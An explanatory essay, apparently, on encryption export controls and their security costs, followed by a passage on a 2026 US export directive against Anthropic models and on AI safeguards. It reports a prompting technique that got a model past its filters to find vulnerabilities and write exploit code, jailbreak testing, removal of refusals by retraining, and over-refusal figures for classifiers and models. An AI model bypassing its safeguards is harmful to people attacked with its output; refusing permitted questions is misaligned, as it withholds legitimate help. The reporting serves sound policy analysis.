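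Any such limit also gets weaker with time. EFF's *Cracking DES* describes how the machine worked alongside nearly 100,000 ordinary computers in another contest in January 1999. Together they tested 245 billion keys a second and found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

### DES, weakened and strengthened

The 56-bit key in DES was a compromise between the NSA, which wanted a shorter key, and IBM, which wanted a longer one. EFF's machine would have broken the cipher in less than an hour with the key length the NSA wanted, but might have taken six and a half years with IBM's.

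Volunteers first broke a DES key in 1997, and they broke a 64-bit key, for a different cipher, in 2002. The compromise therefore deprived DES users of roughly five years of protection against people with ordinary computers. The loss was probably greater against rich governments. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day.

But the same users also got substitution tables strengthened against differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir later calculated that if IBM had picked the tables at random, the attack would have needed only about two million chosen messages instead of 140 trillion.

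A bank worried about thieves probably benefited from this trade, because no thief was going to spend $20 million on a machine to search for the key, whereas a clever outsider might have found a flaw in badly chosen tables. The trade was bad for a foreign ministry worried about the NSA. But the key's length was public, so anyone who thought it too short could encrypt each message three times with different keys. NIST recommended this in 1999 and withdrew DES itself in 2005.

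DES is the easiest of these cases to trace to a government, since the NSA's own historian recorded the bargaining. It also did less harm than most, because users could see the problem and do something about it.

### Weak options that outlived the rules

A browser and a secure website begin each connection by agreeing on a cipher. In the 1990s programmers gave both export-grade options so an American website could still communicate with a foreign customer's browser. The rules of January 2000 made these options unnecessary, but many programmers and website operators kept them to support old software. In 2015 and 2016 researchers found three ways to exploit the remaining export-grade options, called FREAK, Logjam and DROWN.

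Two of these attacks involve short public keys. A public key must be much longer than the keys in the table above, because an attacker can work backwards from it mathematically instead of trying every possibility. The export-grade options limited public keys to 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) puts the time to factor a 512-bit RSA key at about four days on one powerful server.

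In a FREAK attack, someone who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, changes the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for export-grade encryption. The website sends back a 512-bit key. A well-written browser would reject a key it hadn't asked for, but CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) warned that some software accepted it. The attacker can then factor the key and read or change whatever the user sends. Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome had the bug.

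Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol that browsers and websites follow, so it worked without a bug in the browser. A website signs the numbers it sends for the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key, but the signature doesn't cover the strength of encryption the site has chosen. An attacker can therefore pass off export-grade numbers as ordinary ones. Most of the work of breaking the export-grade numbers depends only on a large prime number, and 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes. After a week of computation on each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break a connection in about 70 seconds.

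DROWN exploited SSLv2, a protocol from the mid-1990s that no up-to-date browser still used. The attacker records modern connections to a website, then looks for another server, perhaps the company's mail server, that has the same private key and still accepts SSLv2. The attacker sends that server thousands of altered copies of part of a recorded connection. Its replies use 40-bit export-grade keys and gradually reveal the secret needed to decrypt the connection. The attack could decrypt about one in 900 recorded connections, in under eight hours and for $440 of rented computing.

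A large share of servers was vulnerable to each attack when researchers announced it. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the whole internet every day.

| Attack | Announced | Secure sites among the million most popular | Secure servers with certificates that browsers trust | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
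| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% | – |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 25% | 22% | 33% |

The NSA's own website was open to FREAK.

Adrian and colleagues blame the old export policy, and point out that the 512-bit limit was supposed to keep encryption weak enough for only the NSA to break. After twenty years of advances in computing and mathematics, university researchers could break it too. The criticism is partly fair, since nobody would have written the export-grade options without the rules. But anyone could have deleted those options in the fifteen years after the rules changed. Operators acted quickly once they had a reason to, and the share of browser-trusted servers vulnerable to FREAK soon fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. DROWN also relied on a protocol that experts already considered insecure for other reasons.

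The percentages count vulnerable servers and don't measure how many people were harmed. DROWN's discoverers had no reason to believe that anyone had used the attack before them. The export rules therefore created a danger that software makers and operators prolonged well after the rules ended, but nobody has shown that it did users much harm.

### Ciphers weaker than their labels

Users of export-grade browsers could find out that they had 40-bit keys. Two European ciphers from the same period were weaker in practice than their nominal strength implied.

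The GEA-1 cipher protected the data connections of many early internet phones. Experts at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, designed it in 1998 with a 64-bit key. Their instructions required it to be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time, and ETSI kept the design secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues got the design from an anonymous source and found that GEA-1 had only 40 bits of strength (*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, 2021).

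GEA-1 combines three shift registers, the same kind of component that Crypto AG used. Two of them hold 64 bits in total, enough for 18 quintillion starting states, but the way the cipher loads the key limits them to 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰), or about one in 17 million. Beierle and colleagues tried a million random designs of the same type, and none lost nearly as much strength. They concluded that the weakness was almost certainly deliberate. They also noted that a French decree of 1998 had lifted some controls on ciphers that an attacker could break in 2⁴⁰ trials, exactly the strength of GEA-1.

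ETSI produced a stronger cipher about a year later, when export rules had eased, and it banned GEA-1 from phones in 2013. But Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S9, and all six still supported it. By then none of the 100 phone operators in one survey used GEA-1, but an attacker with a fake base station could still make a phone switch to it, and in some networks could then recover the key to an earlier conversation that a stronger cipher had protected. The industry added a check for GEA-1 to its certification tests in January 2021, about 23 years after ETSI designed it.

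TEA1, a cipher in the TETRA radio standard, is a worse case. Police forces, armies, railways, pipelines and power companies around the world use TETRA. According to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*, a Philips subsidiary designed the cipher for ETSI in 1996 and 1997. It takes an 80-bit key, but its first step reduces the key to 32 bits. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted the secret design from a Motorola radio and tried every 32-bit key in 52 seconds on one graphics card. By then TEA1 had been in service for about 25 years.

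In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, said that a cipher with a full 80 bits of strength "wouldn't be exportable". One of TEA1's developers told Crypto Museum the same. Murgatroyd also assumed that 32 bits had been enough to withstand brute force 25 years earlier. That is hard to believe, because EFF's machine could have tried every 32-bit key in a twentieth of a second, and a desktop computer testing a million keys a second would have needed 72 minutes.

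Export controls explain why TEA1 was weak but not why its users thought it was strong, since ETSI could have met the same limit with a cipher that openly had a 32-bit key. ETSI showed the design only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. The manufacturers knew about the shorter key and could have warned their customers, who had no way to check it themselves. ETSI (2023) objected to the word "backdoor" because export regulations had determined the cipher's strength. Either way, a railway that believed it had 80-bit encryption had little reason to pay for stronger protection.

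The damage wasn't confined to foreigners either. ETSI reserved a stronger cipher, TEA2, for European police, emergency services and armed forces, so a European power company could not have bought it. (The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models also cut off people who were defending software.)

Replacing TEA1 is slow because a network has to update or replace every radio at once. Meijer and colleagues suggested adding end-to-end encryption as a second layer in the meantime. In 2025 the same team found that one cipher sold for this purpose had a nominally 128-bit key with an effective length of 56 bits, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* reports that TEA4, a rarely used relative of TEA1, also has an effective key length of 56 bits. In November 2023 ETSI announced that it would publish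 all the TETRA ciphers, including the replacements it had planned to keep secret (ETSI 2023).

### The Clipper chip

Anyone with enough computing power can break encryption that uses a short key. Key escrow was meant to give access only to the police. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The cipher's 80-bit key made it far stronger than any encryption American companies could freely export.

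Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, the key for that call encrypted with the permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the block was genuine. If the test failed, the receiving chip refused to decrypt the call. Police with a warrant could intercept the block, read the serial number, collect both halves of the permanent key and listen in.

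Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this in 1994. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes the test. Blaze tried random blocks on a test device and found that it would take 42 minutes on average to get one that worked. The receiving chip would accept this block, but the police would find no usable key in it. A criminal could therefore use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access to the messages.

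Blaze's attack on the Clipper chip humiliated the NSA, as newspapers reported, but it didn't let anyone eavesdrop on the chip's users. It hindered police wiretaps, and it took 42 minutes, which is not very practical for a phone call. The larger worry about escrow was that somebody would steal the keys or misuse the access. Clipper provided no test of this, because hardly anyone apart from the government bought the telephones.

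A later case suggests that the worry about escrow was reasonable. In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to about a hundred people, including the Greek prime minister, by using wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges for the police. Those functions had nothing to do with encryption, but intruders could have misused an escrow system in the same way.

### Dual EC and the Juniper break-in

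Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and someone who can predict those numbers doesn't have to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved several random number generators, including Dual EC, which came from the NSA.

The Dual EC generator relies on two fixed public values. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the values might know a secret number linking them. Anyone who knew that number could predict all of the generator's later output from a small sample.

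A toy version of the generator uses remainders after dividing by 23 instead of the real generator's points on an elliptic curve. Its public values are 5 and 10. The secret link between them is 3, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10.

Suppose the generator's hidden state is 7 and all remainders are from division by 23. The generator publishes the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and replaces its state with the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. An eavesdropper who knows the secret link, the exponent 3, cubes the published 17 to get 4,913, which also leaves a remainder of 14. The eavesdropper now knows the new hidden state and can work out that the next output, the remainder of 5¹⁴, will be 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret exponent by trial and error. With the real values that would take far too long, so only the person who chose them can use the trick.

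In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had written the standard to give itself access, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and dropped the generator the following year. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a popular programming toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew the secret number.

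In 2008 Juniper Networks, an American company, began using Dual EC in some of the firewalls it makes to protect business and government networks. It replaced one of the public values with its own and intended to run the output through a second generator, which would have made the trick useless. But a programming error kept the second generator from running.

In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced a constant in its random number generator with one of their own. If they knew how their constant was related to the generator's other constant, as they presumably did, they could decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private. Juniper didn't announce the discovery until December 2015. It later told members of Congress that a foreign government was responsible.

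Dual EC's design had a place for a secret key, so the intruders who broke into Juniper could take over the access by changing a single value, which is easy to overlook among thousands of lines of code. The NSA didn't carry out the break-in, no law made Juniper use Dual EC, and the intruders would have had to work much harder without the company's programming error. Still, this is the clearest known case of an enemy turning a built-in weakness against the people it was supposed to protect. The weakness came from the NSA's influence over standards, where outsiders had the least chance to object. By contrast, the White House had announced Clipper openly, and critics and customers had rejected it.

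### What the governments gained

The harm to security has to be weighed against the intelligence gained, most of which is still secret. The Crypto AG operation shows that weakened ciphers could be enormously valuable to the countries that knew about the weaknesses, but there is no comparable account of what the NSA learned from 40-bit software.

There are only hints that anyone exploited the weakness in TETRA. According to documents that Snowden leaked, American and Australian agencies collected TETRA signals from Indonesian security forces during a 2007 climate conference in Bali. The documents don't show whether the agencies used TEA1's short key to do it.

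We can't see the gain, but that doesn't mean it was small. The gain and the harm came at different times. An agency benefits from a 40-bit limit only while nobody else has the computing power to break 40-bit encryption, and that period was over by 1995, when the French researcher broke Netscape's exported encryption. Users of servers vulnerable to DROWN were still exposed 21 years later, when a criminal with $440 could get most of what the limit could have given the NSA.

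### Insecurity with other causes

The controls only partly explain why many people had no encryption at all. American companies could export strong encryption freely from 2000, but it took until about the end of 2016 for Firefox users to load half their web pages over encrypted connections. Beierle and colleagues cite a survey of 100 phone operators in which 38 preferred to send data unencrypted, although better ciphers than GEA-1 were available.

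Even criminals were slow to adopt encryption. American courts reported that police encountered it in only 22 of the roughly 1,200 wiretaps that ended in 2000, and that it never stopped them from learning what people had said. Inman's remark about supply without demand seems to have stayed true for years after the export rules ended.

Ordinary mistakes unrelated to export rules also did a great deal of damage. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a programming error in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from about one in six trusted web servers. Of the flaws that Meijer and colleagues reported in TETRA in 2023, only the short key in TEA1 was an export limit. One of the worst affects radios whichever cipher they use. Researchers could have found it in the public part of the standard, but Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the ciphers discouraged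 anyone from looking.

The largest exposure Adrian and colleagues found was also an engineering failure. Many systems used the same few 1024-bit primes to agree on keys, and these primes were twice the length the export rules had allowed. Adrian and colleagues estimated that hardware costing about $13 million could do the preparatory work for one such prime in a year. The hardware's owner could then have eavesdropped on about two-thirds of the virtual private networks that companies use to connect their offices, and on a quarter of the servers that administrators log into remotely.

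The 2015 paper "Imperfect Forward Secrecy" suggests that the NSA may have decrypted VPN traffic by doing one large computation for a prime number that many servers shared. Leaked descriptions of how the agency decrypts this traffic fit the method well, although they don't rule out other explanations. Mathematicians had long known that sharing a prime reduced the computation needed to attack each connection, but most of the people who built the software apparently did not.

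## Export controls on AI models

Export controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption, and in 2025 and 2026 American officials tried using them on powerful AI models. The Biden administration wrote a general rule on model weights. The Trump administration dropped it within four months and later restricted two models by sending a letter to one company.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule mostly concerned AI chips and capped how many some countries could buy. But it also put model weights on the Commerce Department's control list for the first time, so a company would have needed a licence to send the weights of its most powerful models to much of the world. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations during training, a hundred times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft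 treaty.

The rule exempted weights that anyone could already download and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. President Clinton had rejected this kind of reasoning for encryption in 1996.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". So nobody found out how well the rule would have worked. It would have made little difference to ordinary users, because they use a model on the company's servers and never receive the weights.

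### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, used smaller AI systems as filters to check each conversation and pass most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking filters, only to vetted organisations. At launch, Anthropic warned that models this capable could help malicious people cause serious harm in ways that other sources could not. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. They didn't find one, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress in a brief test.

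Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The restrictions also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick did not say why they were necessary. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that, according to a customer that later sued the government, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

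Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. By contrast, Netscape could sell Americans a browser with stronger encryption in the 1990s because the rules for finished software depended on where it went.

The two sides gave very different accounts of what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its filters. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier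 AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said no such review was required.

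Officials may have had another reason. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says they worried that one organisation with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. There was also a single-source report that a China-linked group had used Mythos and might copy it, though Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. Concern about China still fits the order better than the jailbreak does. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, so barring foreigners makes more sense as a response to fears that a foreign laboratory was copying the model.

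### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time".

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

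Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised officials computing power for the government's own tests and early access to future models that were significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security.

This exchange resembles the one in 1996, when companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to work on key recovery. In both cases the government used its control over a current product to influence later ones. But the 1996 terms appeared in published regulations that any company could use, whereas Lutnick and Anthropic agreed on these terms in private.

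They may also affect whether other companies cooperate with the government voluntarily. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to, if they chose, show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company didn't cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

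### What an "is informed" letter does

Officials normally control an export by publishing a rule that describes the item in technical terms. A much faster method is an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's export control bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule.

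The method was familiar, but nobody had used it on this scale. Lutnick cited two legal powers. The export regulations let officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

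Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a short list of countries, but that Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country, who all needed the same licence. He also did not explain how military intelligence agencies might use the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but says there was no precedent for basing a worldwide restriction on this regulation.

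In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler testified a month later that there had been no interagency review, which partly answered the first question.

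### Is an answer an export?

American law counts sending a controlled item abroad as an export, and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. It is far from clear that answering a user's question counts as either. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, for example, the answer crosses the border, but the weights stay on a server.

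In 2016 the export control bureau said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because nothing has been revealed. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reasoning applies to Fable's users, since they never see its weights, architecture or source code. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

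In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein thinks it did so because existing law had not traditionally covered remote access. The bill's passage is good evidence that existing law does not cover it, but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that officials may already have.

The government had the strongest legal case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because they probably did receive controlled technology. But Rozenshtein observes that Anthropic might have needed these same researchers to fix the problem, which made this the part of the order most likely to be counterproductive.

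The government's best argument is that someone can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. A rival laboratory might send Fable 5 a million programming problems and train its own model on the solutions. The resulting model could have many of Fable 5's abilities, even though the laboratory never obtained its weights. On this view, supplying enough answers amounts to exporting the model. Anthropic also treats distillation as a danger, since it has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models and gave Fable 5 a filter to detect attempts.

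The Harvard Law Review essay replies by comparing models to ordinary software. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answer one. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending them controlled object code can be an ordinary export, although answering their questions doesn't send the weights abroad.

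Distillation also doesn't justify such a broad order. Copying a model this way takes a huge number of carefully chosen questions, so officials could have asked Anthropic to limit suspicious accounts or block users in particular countries, without cutting off a Canadian lawyer who asked ten questions a day.

Rozenshtein suggests that even if a model doesn't qualify as technology under the regulations, its instructions for a controlled hacking tool might, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Officials could then restrict particular answers, which the next section discusses. This approach doesn't fit this order well, because Lutnick named two models and no particular kind of answer.

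Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing mainly that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge therefore ruled on whether the order was legal. Phil Karn's case also ended without a final ruling, because the encryption rules changed.

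Legion might not have won. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that some lawyers had expected an earlier government sanction on Anthropic to fail as soon as it reached court, but the company was still fighting it in June. Judges tend to defer to officials who invoke national security, as Judge Richey did in the case over Karn's disk.

### Did other models have the same ability?

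The shutdown affected people who were using the models to protect software. Woodward and Rogoyski say businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no right to compensation under their contracts. American security teams also lost access, even though the order was aimed at foreigners.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. More than 40 people, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and the security company Sophos, had signed it by the first Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The number later passed 100. The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, while attackers could do the same things with other models, including Chinese ones.

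Stamos said officials seemed alarmed that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, a short demonstration that a vulnerability is real. Attackers can turn these demonstrations into working attacks, but defenders also need them to understand what to fix. He said only the Mythos models could go on to build a complete attack by themselves. Many of the people who signed worked for companies that used or sold such tools, so they had a commercial interest in getting the models back. They also knew more than most people about how defenders used them.

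Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had better evidence than most of them because Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report. According to Techzine, she said she was the only outside expert to have read it and that it did not describe a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique simple but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed any risk that attackers would use it.

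Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. It said that its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller and older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the same models could check it. The company also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined its old and new filters and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

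These tests show that the behaviour in Amazon's report was common, but they do not show that Fable 5 was no more dangerous than other models. It was the same model as Mythos 5, and only the filters stopped the public from using its full hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an independent test in July that suggests how much those abilities might matter. British and American government institutes gave Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component. It never gained full control of the software, whereas the best closed models, tested with some safeguards off, did so with about twenty of the vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

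Keeping the strongest closed models from attackers probably denied them stronger abilities in the summer of 2026. Anthropic says the technique Amazon found could not have led to those abilities. Sacks evidently thought the technique was much more serious than that, but the government did not give its evidence in the letter.

The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts restricting a model only if it gives an adversary something new with restricting any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test, which the Biden administration's exemptions also followed. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second, because a government that waits for proof may act after the ability has spread. But the second test could cover nearly every leading model. He worries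 that officials will drift towards it because it is easier to administer, as they don't have to track what every other model can do.

Officials could restrict the second kind of ability fairly by publishing a technical threshold and applying it to every company. Mayer Brown suggests that the export control bureau could use an existing temporary category for new technologies. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which made it harder to believe that officials were applying a general standard.

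### What a hosted model lets a regulator do

A shutdown like the one in June would have been impossible with PGP, because once Phil Zimmermann's friends had put the program online, nobody could withdraw it, whatever a court decided. A company that keeps a model on its own servers has much more control over it, and so does a government that can give the company orders.

| What someone might want to do | PGP, released in 1991 | Fable 5, on Anthropic's servers |
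|---|---|---|
| Withdraw it | Nobody could recall the copies | Anthropic switched it off for everyone within hours |
| Correct a fault | Each user had to install a new version | Anthropic could add one filter for every user |
| Choose the users | Anyone with a copy could pass it on | Anthropic could admit or remove each customer |
| Look for misuse | Zimmermann could not see what people encrypted | Anthropic keeps all conversations for 30 days |

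A regulator can therefore wait for evidence before acting, and can undo a mistake. Officials in the 1990s had to decide whether an encryption program was dangerous before it left the country, whereas Lutnick could restrict Fable 5 after its release, require changes and then let it return. This is an advantage, but it also makes it tempting to restrict a model before explaining why.

Storing conversations is an even bigger change. The White House wanted the Clipper chip to let police with a warrant decrypt telephone calls, but hardly anyone outside government bought it. Anthropic can already read what its customers send to Fable 5 without anyone's encryption key. It says it keeps the conversations to catch attackers who spread their work over many harmless-looking requests, logs each time an employee views them, and almost always deletes them after 30 days. Since Anthropic has also promised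 to report malicious activity to the government, customers have to trust both the company and the government to define "malicious" narrowly.

These powers last only while the weights stay on the company's servers. If someone stole Fable's weights, or distilled a good enough copy, Anthropic could switch off its own service but not the copy. An American regulator also can't withdraw Kimi K3 from people who have downloaded it, and export controls generally exempt software in the public domain, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. Stamos warned that Chinese open-weight models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws, so customers who lost Fable had alternatives. Another sudden shutdown would give them a reason to switch before the next one, much as German banks had turned to Brokat because American browsers had weak encryption.

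## Limiting what AI systems tell their users

The June 2026 order cut people off from two whole models. An AI company can be more selective by keeping a model running and blocking only the answers that would help someone cause serious harm. It can do this by choosing the training data, training the model to refuse, or screening requests and replies with separate programs. Most of the evidence about how well these methods work comes from biology.

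### Removing dangerous text from the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows from an enormous collection of documents, so a developer can try to keep it ignorant of a subject by leaving out the documents about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch on different versions of the same collection. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, small by today's standards.

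The team began with a list of words that are common in papers about risky biology, such as "pathogen", and flagged the documents that contained enough of them to raise concern. For the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document, 8–9% of the collection. For a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

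The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, but no better than chance on one test of risky biology. The team then retrained them for 10,000 steps on text about the missing subjects, but the models were highly resistant to learning it. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had usually failed within several hundred steps of such retraining.

Filtering is therefore the most promising of the three methods for a company that plans to release its weights. But these tests measured only small models' recall of certain facts, so they don't show whether filtering would keep a large model from helping someone in a laboratory. The filtered models could also use dangerous text that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has already found the text may not need the model much, though a model could still help by explaining it.

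Filtering a model's training data hurts experts the most, because a virologist gets a model with the same gaps in its knowledge as everyone else's. The team suggests that a company could keep the removed material in a separate database and let the model use it only for trusted users. That would work only while the company runs the model itself.

### Refusals and classifiers

A developer can instead let the model learn the material and then train it to decline certain requests. The model can consider context, so it might explain how a vaccine works but refuse to help someone make a virus resistant to it. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and Gomes cites evidence that people who can retrain a model can remove its refusals quickly and cheaply.

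The third method uses classifiers, such as the filters that check conversations with Fable 5. A company can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model. But a classifier isn't part of the model's weights, so it doesn't control a copy of the model that someone runs on their own computers.

Users often can't tell whether a classifier or the model itself stopped them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the two separately for Anthropic's Opus 5 on a test made up of harmless questions that sound harmful. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the questions and the model refused another 6.2%, so nearly three-quarters of the mistakes came from the classifier.

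| Method | What it blocks | Who loses by it | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Knowledge the model would otherwise have | Experts in the filtered subject | Largely survives |
| Training the model to refuse | Requests the model recognises as dangerous | People with harmless questions on sensitive subjects | Easy to remove |
| Separate classifiers | Requests and replies that look dangerous | The same people | Stays behind on the company's servers |

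A company that screens conversations can also notice who is asking. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked them though no law required it to.

### How often models refuse harmless questions

Most people who ask about biology or medicine never encounter these safeguards. *HealMed* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on medical questions in nine languages, and the model refused 0.06% of them. The safeguards cause problems when a harmless question resembles a dangerous one.

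In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, measured both kinds of mistake. Fifteen experts wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer for anyone. The team then asked each of 52 models every question ten times.

The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also refused 24% of the permitted questions, mostly on subjects close to the boundary. Most models refused less than 2% of the permitted questions. The best open-weight model, without any tampering, refused only 47% of the dangerous questions.

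Stricter safeguards don't always affect permitted questions this much. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions when the team first tested it and 73.5% in July, while its treatment of permitted questions hardly changed. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate for dangerous questions fell from 67% to 52%. Customers can't rely on such measurements for long, because a company can change a model's safeguards without changing its name.

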